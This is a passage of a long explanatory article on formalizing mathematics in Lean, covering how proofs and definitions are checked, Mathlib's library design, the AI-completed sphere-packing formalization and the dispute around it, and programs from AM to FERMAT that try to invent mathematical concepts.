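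These examples are also famous successes, so they make the process look more reliable than it is. Weil's 1946 foundations solved the problem he wrote them for, but Milne reports that algebraic geometers used them for about fifteen years before schemes replaced them. When Robert Langlands decided to learn algebraic geometry in 1964–65, he read Weil's book. A year later, as a student at Harvard, Milne took a course that taught the subject with schemes.

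## What does a proof assistant check, and what does it leave to people?

A proof assistant can check that a definition makes sense in its formal language and that a proof is correct. People have to decide whether the definition captures the idea they had in mind, and whether others should build on it. For example, a proof assistant would accept both Weil's foundations of algebraic geometry and the schemes that replaced them.

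### How Lean checks a proof

Every object in Lean has a type. The number 7, for example, has the type `Nat`, which contains the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean checks a proof by working out its type and comparing that type with the statement.

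A small part of the program, called the kernel, does this checking. People rarely write the objects by hand because, as Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) point out in *Thinking Machines*, even a rigorous textbook proof leaves out much that its formal version must spell out. Instead, people type commands called tactics, and after each one Lean shows what they still have to prove. The tactics assemble the object, and the kernel checks it at the end. If a tactic has a bug or a language model makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the result, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

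Proofs in Lean normally rest on three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets people treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. The third lets them pick an object from any type that has at least one. Anyone can add more axioms, including false ones, so Lean has a `#print axioms` command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

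In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, and the list of axioms then shows that the theorem depends on an unproved claim. A team can therefore write down all its statements first and prove them in any order. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, is formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), he is assuming the mathematics known up to about the 1980s for now. Patrick Massot warns in *Why formalize mathematics?* that such unproved statements can contain unnoticed errors, although he thinks the result can still be more reliable than ordinary mathematics.

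### Definitions that pass the check

Here are two definitions and a theorem in Lean. `Prop` is the type of statements, and the symbols ∧, ∨, ∀ and ∣ mean "and", "or", "for every" and "divides".

```
def GoodPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  n > 1 ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

def BadPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  n > 1 ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1

theorem bad_prime_is_seven (n : Nat) (h : BadPrime n) : n = 7 := by
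  have h1 : n = 1 := h.2 n (Nat.dvd_refl n)
  have h2 : n > 1 := h.1
  omega
```

`GoodPrime` is the usual definition of a prime. `BadPrime` leaves out "or d = n". Lean accepts both, because every symbol has a meaning and the types fit together. But every number divides itself, so a number that satisfied `BadPrime` would have to equal 1 and also be greater than 1, which is impossible. The theorem that every `BadPrime` equals 7 is therefore true, because there are no counterexamples, and the same proof would work for 8. Lean would also accept the definition of a "blue" number from an earlier section, which applies to some numbers but is useless.

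A formal statement can fail to say what was intended even if it introduces no new definitions. In Lean Zulip's *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (2025), Jason Rute gave the example of a program that needs the fact that 1/2 < 1 and writes it that way in Lean. By default, Lean treats 1 and 2 as natural numbers, whose division rounds down, so 1/2 is 0. The theorem is correct, but it states that 0 < 1. The mistake might not become apparent until the program tries to use the theorem.

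### Reading what a theorem claims

Someone who wants to know what a Lean proof has established can ignore the proof, but has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. Maryna Viazovska's theorem on sphere packing is a good example. She proved in 2016 that the densest way to pack equal balls in eight-dimensional space is to centre them on the points of a pattern called the E8 lattice, and she won a Fields Medal in 2022. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, state the theorem in Lean as

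```
SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

The definitions behind it are short:

- A packing is a set of centres and a positive distance, the separation, such that any two centres are at least that far apart. Each ball's radius is half the separation.
- The density is the share of a huge region that the balls fill, taken as a limit as the region grows.
- The packing constant is the least number that no packing's density exceeds.
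- The E8 packing has separation √2. Its centres are the points whose eight coordinates are all whole numbers, or all halves of odd numbers, and add up to an even number.

The proof uses much harder notions, such as modular forms, but none of them appears in the statement, so the reader does not have to check their definitions.

Small slips still matter. If somebody had typed a quarter of the separation for the radius, each ball would have 1/256 of its proper volume, and both sides of the equation would shrink by the same factor. The theorem would still be provable, but "density" would no longer have its usual meaning. Comparing the E8 density with its known value, π⁴/384, would expose the mistake.

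Existing definitions make auditing easier. Mathlib had a definition of the zeta function and a statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof, so someone auditing a proof would have only a short statement to read. Auditors must also check that the code before a theorem has not changed what its words mean. Rute explained that a tool called SafeVerify checks this, along with the proof objects and axioms. One library on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, is about an Erdős problem and comes with a similar check. A short, separate file states the theorem using only Mathlib, and a program called comparator confirms that the library proves exactly that statement from the standard axioms.

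No such tool can tell whether the agreed statement is the right one. A contributor to Lean Zulip, an online forum for Lean users, explained that this would mean comparing a formal definition with an informal idea, which cannot be done formally. Logicians had the same difficulty with Turing's definition of calculation.

### Perfectoid spaces

Most of the famous early formalizations were long proofs about simple objects, such as maps with four colours or stacked balls. In 2019 Buzzard, Massot and Johan Commelin finished a project whose goal was to define perfectoid spaces in Lean. Scholze had introduced these spaces in 2012, and they were a large part of why he won the Fields Medal.

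The definition starts with a prime p and a ring that has a notion of distance or nearness. Call an element bounded if its powers never grow without limit. The ring is perfectoid if it meets four conditions:

- It contains the limits of its own converging sequences.
- The bounded elements together form a bounded set.
- It has an invertible element whose powers shrink to 0 and whose pth power divides p, with a bounded quotient.
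- Every bounded element differs from some pth power by p times a bounded element.

To build one example, we start with the p-adic numbers, in which two numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference. We add a pth root of p, then a pth root of that root, and so on forever, and then fill in the missing limits. The pth root of p satisfies the third condition because its pth power is p.

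A perfectoid space looks, near each point, like the space attached to a perfectoid ring. The four conditions take only a few lines to state in Lean, but every term in them must already be defined there. The three mathematicians had to formalize a large amount of topology and algebra to define the attached space. They proved no deep theorem about perfectoid spaces, but they showed that a proof assistant could express the complicated objects that research mathematicians were studying.

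### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Scholze asked the Lean community to check one of his proofs. He and Dustin Clausen were developing condensed mathematics, which Massot describes as a better framework for work that mixes arithmetic, geometry and functional analysis. A theorem about "liquid" vector spaces was essential to their treatment of the real numbers. Scholze thought the theorem might be his most important result, but he still had slight doubts about the proof and suspected that nobody else had gone through the details.

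A team led by Commelin had checked the technical core, the part that worried Scholze, by the end of May 2021, and finished the whole theorem in July 2022. The final statement is only a few lines long, but the team had to define condensed groups and several other kinds of object before they could write it down. They then proved standard facts about these definitions so that readers could check that they behaved as expected. A mathematician would notice that `BadPrime` is wrong in the same way, by asking whether 7 satisfies it.

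Scholze wrote in June 2021 that the project had taught him why his proof works. He had not understood why the proof had to leave the real numbers for a ring of series with whole-number coefficients. While proving a lemma, the team had to formalize some facts about convex sets, which contain the line segment between any two of their points. This made him realise that the proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers. Commelin also found that a simpler object, which the team could write down explicitly, could replace a complicated one from the earlier literature.

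Lean contributed to Scholze's insight only by making people write everything down. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that formalizing can do more than confirm what mathematicians already know. In *What formalized mathematics is all about* (2024), Adam Topaz, who worked on the project, recommends that people first agree on what an object must do and construct it later. Contributors then have to work with the object's general properties, because they can't rely on the details of a construction that nobody has written yet.

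### How Mathlib chooses its definitions

Since 2017, more than 600 contributors have built Mathlib into a single connected library of about two million lines. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), by the number theorist Alex Kontorovich, explains that the code on manifolds has to work with the code on groups and on algebraic geometry, without conflicting names or conventions. The code also has to be fast, because nobody can do research if Lean takes more than a few seconds to respond to each new line. Human reviewers examine every contribution before it goes in.

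The first attempt to define schemes in Lean, by Buzzard and some of his students, shows why a correct definition may not be enough. If we start with the whole numbers and allow division by 2, and then by 3, we get the fractions whose denominators have no prime factors except 2 and 3. Allowing division by 6 straight away gives the same fractions. Mathematicians treat the two results as one ring, but in Lean they are different objects because they are constructed differently, so a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other.

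Mathlib solves this by describing the ring instead of building it. A ring S comes from R by allowing division by f if three things are true:

- f has an inverse in S.
- Every element of S is an element of R divided by a power of f.
- Two elements of R become equal in S only if multiplying both by some power of f makes them equal in R.

Both constructions in the example satisfy this description, so any theorem that relies only on the description covers both.

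In programming, an object's interface, or API, is the set of properties through which people use it. Mathlib builds the real numbers out of sequences of fractions, but hardly anyone who uses them needs to know that. People instead use lemmas such as "every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound". If a contributor replaced the construction, the theorems that use only these lemmas would still work.

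*Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* describes how contributors find such definitions. They usually choose among several equivalent versions, weighing generality against readability and ease of use. They test candidates by proving the standard theorems and drop any that turn out unwieldy. This process applies Scholze's advice about finding definitions through problems on a small scale.

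Kontorovich uses the term "canonization" for turning a one-off formalization into part of the library, which others call "canonicalization". Bessis quotes him as saying that the result must be "general, reusable, coherent, efficient, and compatible with the rest". Kontorovich adds that the process is extremely difficult and slow, and that it often changes the definitions and the interface, and sometimes even the theorem.

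### The sphere-packing dispute

Sidharth Hariharan was an exchange student in Lausanne when he and Viazovska started formalizing her eight-dimensional proof in 2024. He wanted to learn the mathematics from the person who had discovered it. Other mathematicians joined them, and in June 2025 they opened the project to the public. By then they had written the main definitions and a blueprint, a plan in ordinary mathematical language that divides the proof into small steps.

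That autumn a start-up called Math, Inc. offered help from its AI system, Gauss, which filled about 30 gaps. The company then stopped writing, and on 30 January 2026 its chief executive told Hariharan that Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional proof.

Gauss finished the eight-dimensional formalization in five days, when the project team had expected to need another six months. The code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 and was later cut to 60,000. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) adds that Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional theorem, by Viazovska and four colleagues, in two weeks. The company gave it only the paper proving that theorem, although the work built on the eight-dimensional result. The code reached 500,000 lines before Gauss reduced it to about 200,000.

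Nobody found an error in the proof. According to the Lean community blog's *The Sphere Packing Project*, the maintainers checked that Gauss had left their definitions unchanged, used only the standard axioms and not tampered with Lean itself. Avigad's *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that the formal proof was "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team wanted to understand the theorem better and build a library that others could use. They objected because they worried that the company would declare the project finished, which would remove any incentive to clean up the code. They also feared for their share of the credit, since most of them were early in their careers. Hariharan had planned for a student to write a thesis on part of the proof.

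Massot, whose comment Bessis quotes, was the harshest. He predicted that AI companies would turn the field into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less glamorous projects.

Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. responded in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* that the company had been too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, and that the complete proof had come as a surprise. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said. He said he understood why the company's conduct might have looked like deliberate secrecy, and he promised more care in future. The company shared the announcement with the team and agreed to help revise the code. In March, Avigad described the community as cautiously optimistic.

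Both sides agreed that the code needed work. Hariharan and colleagues found that generating the proof had been easier than shortening it. Gauss proved the same things repeatedly and sometimes proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2.

In Lean Zulip's *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026), Buzzard asked whether Gauss had needed any new definitions. Chris Birkbeck, a member of the project, thought people had written all the important ones. He had another AI program list the rest, and it counted 161, mostly basic ones such as "the complex numbers with positive real part". Almost none had an interface. The one exception he found was a less general version of a definition already in Mathlib. The episode is impressive evidence about proving theorems but weak evidence about creating concepts, because Gauss started with the concepts it needed.

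### Can language models write good definitions?

According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language, began to work in earnest in 2026. In an earlier test, in 2025, Lan Zhang and colleagues had language models translate definitions from Wikipedia (Def_Wiki) and research papers (Def_ArXiv) into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. The models did poorly, worse than on competition problems, and often used terms that Isabelle's libraries did not contain. Supplying relevant definitions from the libraries reduced such errors by up to 43%.

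Lu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization via Conceptual Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, built a similar aid for Lean from more than 26,000 Mathlib definitions. They found that models also confuse different versions of one concept, such as the definitions of "neighbourhood" for spaces with distances and for general topological spaces. The aid improved the accuracy of translated theorems by an average of 29.9% over the same models without it, though a language model, not a person, judged whether each translation kept its meaning.

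Lu and colleagues also used problems that don't name the concept needed to solve them. One asks for a proof that, among any six people, three all know each other or three are all strangers. Their system first has a language model rewrite the problem in terms of a graph. Euler had to work out how to do this himself, but the model could learn it from books.

In these studies, someone had already thought of the concept. Long formalizations are a harder test, because the prover has to decide what to define. In September 2025 Gauss formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are among large numbers. Filippo Nuccio searched the code for the two words Lean uses to introduce new kinds of structure, and found neither. He thought a human team would have invented new structures to organise so large a project. Rute counted about 30 definitions, all basic.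 Another contributor, Alfredo Moreira-Rosa, blamed the instructions, because in his experience AI programs write proper abstractions when asked.

In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) partly tested this by having Claude Code formalize a theorem by Grothendieck, which implies, roughly, that a space has no holes of higher dimension than its own. They wrote the statement themselves, using only Mathlib's definitions, so that the program could not make the theorem trivial by defining its terms badly. They also supplied a textbook proof. The program finished in nine active days and wrote about 5,000 lines.

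Nugent, an expert on Mathlib, spent a week reviewing the code. The program had made 62 definitions of its own, and he judged exactly one to be right, a counterpart for closed sets of something that Mathlib already had for open sets. Another was simply a new name for "n is less than the dimension of X", which stopped Lean's automatic tactics from recognising the expression. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex then spent two weeks revising the code in response to the review:

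| Part of the code | First review | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Dozens, often too specific or unnecessary | No noticeable improvement |
| Theorems | Proved only what the next step needed | Made every requested change, but found almost none unprompted |
| Interface for cohomology | None | A file of almost 800 lines, with lemmas added whenever a proof needed one |
| Interface for dimension | None | Close to Mathlib's standard |

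The programs did well when a request was specific or the object was simple, which partly supports Moreira-Rosa. But the difficult part was knowing what to request, and Nugent did that. The evidence comes from one project with one reviewer, who was also one of the researchers, so it can't settle what other systems or later models can do. It agrees with what Birkbeck found in Gauss's code.

Several groups now let AI programs organise libraries as well as add to them. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent mention a project in which thousands of agents formalized 26 textbooks, producing more than 45,000 definitions and theorems. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a library for research in economics and computation. When its program formalizes a paper, it moves the statements it selects as useful for other papers into a shared collection, and people check that the translated statements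 match the paper. *Lean Pool* (2026) presents an AI-maintained archive of formal mathematics. Tau Ceti, a new library for AI-written formalizations under human direction, is meant to be general and reusable, but its creators say they are not trying to curate and digest mathematics as Mathlib does.

Buzzard said in 2025 that he would be "elated" if a company finished his Fermat project before he did. He was much less sure how well AI would handle definitions in Mathlib's style, and had started a separate project to formalize modern definitions to that standard.

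## What happened when programs were built to invent concepts?

Gangloff reports in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) that Anthropic's language model Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days, largely by itself. Gangloff describes this and other recent AI results as work within a fairly fixed set of concepts, towards a goal that someone else had stated.

Since the 1970s, a few researchers have built programs that start with a small stock of concepts and some rules for making new ones, but no theorem to prove. Such a program can produce definitions forever, and nearly all of them will be as useless as the "blue" numbers. It therefore needs a way to score how interesting a definition is, usually before anyone has used it.

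### AM

Douglas Lenat built the first well-known program of this kind, AM, for his doctorate at Stanford. It started with 115 concepts, such as sets, lists, equality and the union of two sets, but had no numbers and no notion of proof (Lenat, 1976). AM stored each concept as a form with about 25 slots, including "Definition", "Examples", "Generalizations" and "Worth", and most of the slots were blank at first. AM only chose slots and tried to fill them in, but this often created new concepts with blank slots of their own.

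Lenat wrote about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide AM. Some proposed tasks, some carried them out, and others estimated how interesting a concept was. AM kept the proposed tasks on an agenda, each with a list of reasons and a priority calculated from them. If a second rule proposed the same task for a different reason, the task's priority rose. AM repeatedly carried out the task at the top of the agenda and added any new tasks that resulted.

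In a chess program, heuristics discard bad moves from a list of legal ones. AM had no such list and could do only what some heuristic proposed, so removing a heuristic made its search smaller. The choice of rules therefore mattered a great deal. These led it from sets to prime numbers:

| Rule of thumb | What AM applied it to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If very few things pass a test, try a weaker test | Equality of sets | "Has the same size as" |
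| Find a standard form for things that count as the same | Collections of the same size | Natural numbers |
| Consider the inverse of an interesting operation | Multiplication | The divisors of a number |
| Look at whatever an operation sends to an extreme | The list of divisors | Numbers with very few or very many divisors |
| Restrict an interesting operation to an interesting subset | Addition and primes | Goldbach's conjecture |

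AM's path to numbers began when it looked for examples of equal sets and found hardly any, so it weakened the test from equality to having the same size. An operation called Canonize then searched for a way to rewrite collections so that those of the same size became identical. Haase (1986) explains in *Discovery Systems* that it succeeded by replacing every item with the symbol T, so that any collection of three things became T, T, T. Lenat later renamed these rows of Ts "numbers", and all of AM's more significant results depended on them.

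AM then reached multiplication in four ways: by repeated addition, by replacing every item in one collection with a copy of another collection, by pairing the members of two sets, and by counting subsets. Counting subsets works because a set with n members has 2ⁿ subsets, so combining two separate sets multiplies their numbers of subsets. The four definitions agreed, so AM raised the "Worth" of multiplication. Such agreement is a sensible clue that a concept matters. Mathematicians also took the agreement between Church's and Gödel's definitions of calculation as a sign that they had found something important.

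AM found the primes through its rule about extremes, because they are the numbers with the fewest divisors apart from 1. The rule also led to numbers such as 12, which has six divisors, more than any smaller number. Lenat didn't know about these numbers and wrote an appendix about them, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them long before. With addition restricted to primes, AM conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as Christian Goldbach had in the eighteenth century. It also conjectured that every number factorises into primes in only one way, but it could not prove anything. Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems in one hour.

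AM found no mathematics on its own that was new to people, and it performed worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. It defined exponentiation but found no obvious properties of it, so it stopped exploring it. It never learned to use remainders, greatest common divisors or the relation "greater than", and without them it could go no further in number theory. It identified the numbers that have no whole-number square root, but never came close to defining fractions. Some of its concepts were worthless, such as an operation that tested whether x equals y and then inserted the answer, "true" or "false", into a set z.

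Lenat thought AM struggled because it produced new concepts but no new heuristics for them. Rules about sets give little guidance about primes. He blamed a lack of hindsight, because AM had to evaluate each new concept before there was evidence of where it would lead. Heuristics, he wrote, are often "merely compiled hindsight". Even so, he thought at first that AM could simply study heuristics as one more subject.

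### Where did AM's results come from?

How much AM tells us about inventing concepts depends on how much of the invention Lenat had already done, which was hard to find out. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticized artificial intelligence researchers for building impressive programs without always stating the theory behind them, and used AM as an example. They found its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance".

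Even the number of rules in AM was uncertain. Lenat's thesis lists 242, but Lenat (1982), replying to a critique of AM, put the number at about 150 in one sense and conceded that some of the rules were very big. He also agreed that the details his critic called obscure were "at the heart of why and how AM worked". These details concerned how AM wrote and tested tiny pieces of code in Lisp, the language in which it stored its definitions.

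In 1984 Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, argued that how a program represents its concepts is crucial. John McCarthy designed Lisp with close ties to the foundations of mathematics, and many mathematical ideas take only a line or two to write in it. As a result, small changes to a useful Lisp definition often give another useful one.

A program can get from equality to size by deleting one condition from a definition. In Lisp, one might define two lists as equal if both are empty, or if neither is empty, their first items are equal, and the rest of one list is equal to the rest of the other. Without the condition about first items, the definition only checks whether both lists run out together, so it tests whether they have the same length. Comparing lengths in this way is the idea behind counting, and a program can make the deletion without any knowledge of numbers.

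Haase, who was rebuilding Lenat's programs at MIT, thought this was correct but incomplete. By his count, AM's first definition of multiplication was one change away from its starting concepts and the divisors of a number were five changes away, so a program that tried everything would eventually have found both. He thought the concepts AM defined along the way led it to these discoveries and marked them as interesting, because each became part of the vocabulary for its next search.

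Haase was much less impressed with Canonize. It recognised only a handful of ways in which lists could count as the same, although it looks like a general method for turning any notion of "the same" into a new kind of object. Mathematicians do this when they construct fractions from pairs of whole numbers by treating 1/2 and 2/4 as the same. Once AM had used Canonize to get numbers, it was of no further use, because numbers were no longer lists of the kind it could handle. Haase's own program, Cyrano, explicitly recorded which objects counted as the same, so that later steps could use this information. It also got from sets to numbers, but he was still developing it when he described it.

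Lenat's next program, EURISKO, was meant to overcome AM's main limitation by inventing heuristics as well as concepts. *EURISKO* (1983) reports that inventing heuristics was much harder than Lenat had expected. The small changes that had worked on mathematical definitions nearly always turned a useful heuristic into a useless or harmful one. Lenat had to design a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of slots, so that changing one slot usually gave a meaningful rule. EURISKO then worked in eight areas, including number theory, chip design and Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of ships. The journalist George Johnson reported that most of its human opponents in a Traveller tournament surrendered after the first few minutes of battle. Traveller has a clear way to tell who has won, which mathematics lacks. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) concluded that AM's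 promise "was not borne out".

### HR and the refactorable numbers

Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh built HR, a program named after the number theorists Godfrey Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. It made the invention of concepts much easier to inspect because it used a small set of general production rules instead of hundreds of heuristics. One rule puts "there is" in front of a variable, another counts how many things satisfy a condition, and another combines two concepts.

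For example, putting "there is a z" in front of the relation x × z = y gives "x divides y". Counting the values of x gives the number of divisors of y, and fixing that number at 2 gives the primes. Combining the number of divisors with "divides" gives the numbers whose number of divisors is itself one of their divisors. The number 8 is one of these, because it has four divisors, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and 4 is among them. HR produced this concept, and *Refactorable Numbers* (Colton, 1999) presented it as a machine invention.

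HR also looked for theorems. *Mathematical Applications of Inductive Logic Programming* explains that HR compared the examples that satisfied its definitions and formed conjectures from them. For instance, if two definitions pick out the same examples, they may be equivalent. In *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh describe how HR sent its conjectures to Otter, a theorem prover, and MACE, a program that searches for counterexamples. HR then used the theorems and proofs about a concept to help estimate how interesting that concept was, and always developed the highest-scoring concept next.

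Its other scores were simple. Concepts that took fewer steps to build scored higher on comprehensibility, and those with fewer inputs scored higher on parsimony. Applicability was the share of known cases that satisfied the definition. Novelty compared the way a concept sorted the examples with the way other concepts sorted them. Productivity measured how often a concept was used to build later ones.

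HR conjectured that every refactorable number leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 8, and its developers proved it. The proof uses the fact that only squares have an odd number of divisors, because the divisors of any other number pair off, as 3 pairs with 4 in 12. A refactorable number is divisible by its number of divisors, so an odd one has an odd number of divisors. It is therefore a square, and every odd square leaves remainder 1. If a refactorable number is twice an odd number m, it has twice as many divisors as m. The number of divisors of m must then divide m, so m has an odd number of divisors and is a square. Twice an odd square leaves remainder 2. The remaining refactorable numbers are multiples of 4, which leave 0 or 4.

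This is a real theorem about a concept that a program had defined, which AM never produced. But the concept wasn't new, since a paper about the same numbers had appeared in 1990. The numbers belong to recreational mathematics, and nobody appears to have found another problem that they help solve. In a Times Higher Education account of the project, HR's developers said they wanted to know why some results in pure mathematics are more interesting than others. HR's scores didn't answer that question, because its most famous concept scored well on simplicity but has had little of the breadth or transfer that Asvin G. lists among the marks of a good concept.

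### Learning what to keep

Later systems learned their vocabulary or their measure of interest from data. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, learned a library of reusable pieces of code. It alternated between solving a collection of programming tasks and reorganising its solutions to find fragments that would shorten them if named. It added the best fragments to its library and trained a neural network to predict which pieces a new task would need. Starting from basic Lisp operations, it recovered standard tools for processing lists, and from physics formulas it recovered parts of vector algebra. DreamCoder's measure of interest was compression, which worked because people had supplied the tasks. A program exploring mathematics without a goal has no such collection of solutions to compress.

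Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, returned to HR's problem with a language model. Their system, FERMAT, stores a theory as a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems. It can take one of three kinds of action:

- Apply one of nine production rules, similar to HR's, to make a new definition.
- Apply one of four rules that make a conjecture, for example that one definition implies another or that nothing satisfies a definition.
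- Ask an automated prover to prove or disprove a conjecture.

A short program called the interestingness measure scores everything in the network, which influences the system's next action. To find a good measure automatically, the researchers needed a way to evaluate measures. They collected 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory book and gave the system a point for each one it reached in a 60-second run. They made a similar list of 67 for the finite field with 27 elements.

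To improve the measures, they used FunSearch, a method in which a language model reads the best programs so far and writes variations on them. They also tried a new version, EvoAbstract, in which the model periodically picks out useful subroutines and saves them for reuse. Both ran for 64 rounds. The table shows the average number of listed items that a run reached:

| How the system chose what to develop | Starting from 0, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
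|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility score | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Equal mixture of HR's scores | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Average of 64 measures by GPT-4o | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Best of those 64 measures | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Evolving the measure clearly helped, but simply asking GPT-4o for one did not, because its measures tended to reward elaborate constructions and then further building on irrelevant ones. The difference between FunSearch and EvoAbstract is too small to mean much. EvoAbstract's results starting from basic arithmetic varied widely across its four runs (standard deviation 10.5), and it did worse than FunSearch from the other two starting points.

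With the best measures, the system started from 0, "next number" and equality and reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. Starting from basic arithmetic, it reached powers and primes. AM had reached roughly the same point almost fifty years earlier, using Lenat's hundreds of rules rather than a handful of general ones. The best score was only about 13% of the 180 items. The system rarely found the conjectures on the list, since there are few correct ways to state one. In the finite field, for example, it defined the operation of adding an element to itself three times but never conjectured that the result is always 0.

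Tsoukalas and colleagues also found that the measures scored equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant statements. Primality was a bottleneck because many later concepts need it. By the time the system reached primality, the network was so large that the system seldom did anything useful with primes.

A deeper limitation of FERMAT's scoring of the measures is that a run earns points only for things in the textbook, and none for a new concept, however brilliant. The process therefore selects measures that are good at rediscovering what people have already chosen.

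### Theorems about concepts that people supply

Supplying the definitions and asking only for theorems avoids much of the difficulty. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called the Conjecturing-Proving Loop. A language model reads a Lean file of definitions and proposes theorems about them. Lean discards any that follow directly from a known theorem. The model then gets up to 16 attempts to prove each remaining statement, using Lean's error messages, and adds the ones it proves to the file, which the next round starts from.

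The researchers chose three little-known notions from topology and named them P1, P2 and P3, so that OpenAI's o3 model could not recall anything about them. P2, the most important here, is what topologists call α-open. A set is open if every point in it has some room around it that is also in the set. The interior of a set is the largest open set inside it, and the closure is the set together with the points at its edge. A set is α-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior.

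For example, take all the numbers between −1 and 1 and remove 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The resulting set is not open, because the removed points come arbitrarily close to 0. It is α-open, because its interior leaves out only 0, the closure of that interior fills in all the gaps, and the interior of that closure is everything between −1 and 1.

Kasaura and colleagues tested whether the system would find the theorem that the intersection of two α-open sets is α-open, which is the hardest part of proving that α-open sets form a topology. The system found and proved it in 5 of 20 runs. A simpler version, in which the model wrote each statement and its proof together, never found it, although it produced an average of 328 theorems per run, compared with 106 for the full system.

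The difference comes from how each system treats difficult theorems. Suppose the model proves a statement in 1% of its attempts. If it has to come up with the statement again before each attempt, it will nearly always fail and move on to something else. With 16 attempts at the same statement, its chance of success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. An easy theorem gains almost nothing from extra attempts, so the system that separates proposing statements from proving them finds a larger share of hard ones. The theorems the model had already proved also helped. When it tried to prove 2,123 of them again, it succeeded on 99% when it could see the earlier ones and 91% when it could not.

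The system did real mathematical work here, but it did not invent α-open sets or any notion built from them. It also had no way to judge whether a theorem was interesting beyond checking that it was new. The researchers could pick out the one that mattered among the hundred or so theorems because a mathematician had published it decades before.

Minimo, a system from 2024, measures how interesting a conjecture is but has a similar restriction. It trains itself on conjectures that it can only just prove, which keeps it away from trivial statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that it can't go beyond the definitions in its starting axioms.

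### Can a proof checker tell valuable mathematics from trivia?

A program can use Lean any number of times to reject false theorems. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) asked in *Flood and Harvest* how much this helps a program find valuable ones. They illustrated the problem with an equation that a computer verifies instantly. It contains the golden ratio, the gamma function and the Riemann zeta function, but it amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

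In their model, F is the infinite set of statements that the checker accepts, and H is the set of valuable statements in F. The program has a list of sets that might be H but does not know which one is. The literature contains only valuable statements and makes up a share α of H. An opponent shows the program statements from the literature one at a time, in the least helpful order. After each one, the program has to produce a statement that the opponent has not yet shown. It can ask the checker whether a given statement is in F. Its score is the share of H that it produces in the long run.

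Their first result is that the checker doesn't help the program work out H. It only identifies F, and every candidate for H inside F passes the check, so only examples from the literature can distinguish the candidates. The checker is still useful because it lets a program cover all the valuable statements without ever asserting a false one, so its unavoidable mistakes are only trivial statements.

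The main result applies to families of candidates that can never be distinguished using the literature. If the literature records a fraction α of valuable mathematics, a program that produces only finitely many trivial statements can cover at most α/2 of the valuable ones, while one that may produce infinitely many can reach 1 − α/2. When α is 40%, these limits are 20% and 80%.

Inside the literature, the program and the opponent compete to reach each statement first, and the opponent can hold the program to half of it, or α/2. Outside the literature, a statement that is valuable under one candidate for H is trivial under another, so a program that must eventually stop producing trivia can't safely produce statements there. A program that may keep producing trivia can slowly work through everything, and so eventually adds the missing 1 − α. The trivia can be very rare, since it is enough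 to allow about √N trivial statements among the first N, or 1,000 in the first million.

Li and colleagues conclude that an endless stream of trivia is provably necessary, which is true for the families they constructed but not in every case. They also examined the model of Aksenov and colleagues, in which mathematics consists of whatever abbreviations can compress. When abbreviations work roughly like decimal notation, one example is enough to identify the right candidate, and the program needs no trivia. When they work like arbitrary strings of letters, the trade-off can return. Aksenov and colleagues found that Mathlib looks much more like decimal notation, so the pessimistic case may not be realistic.

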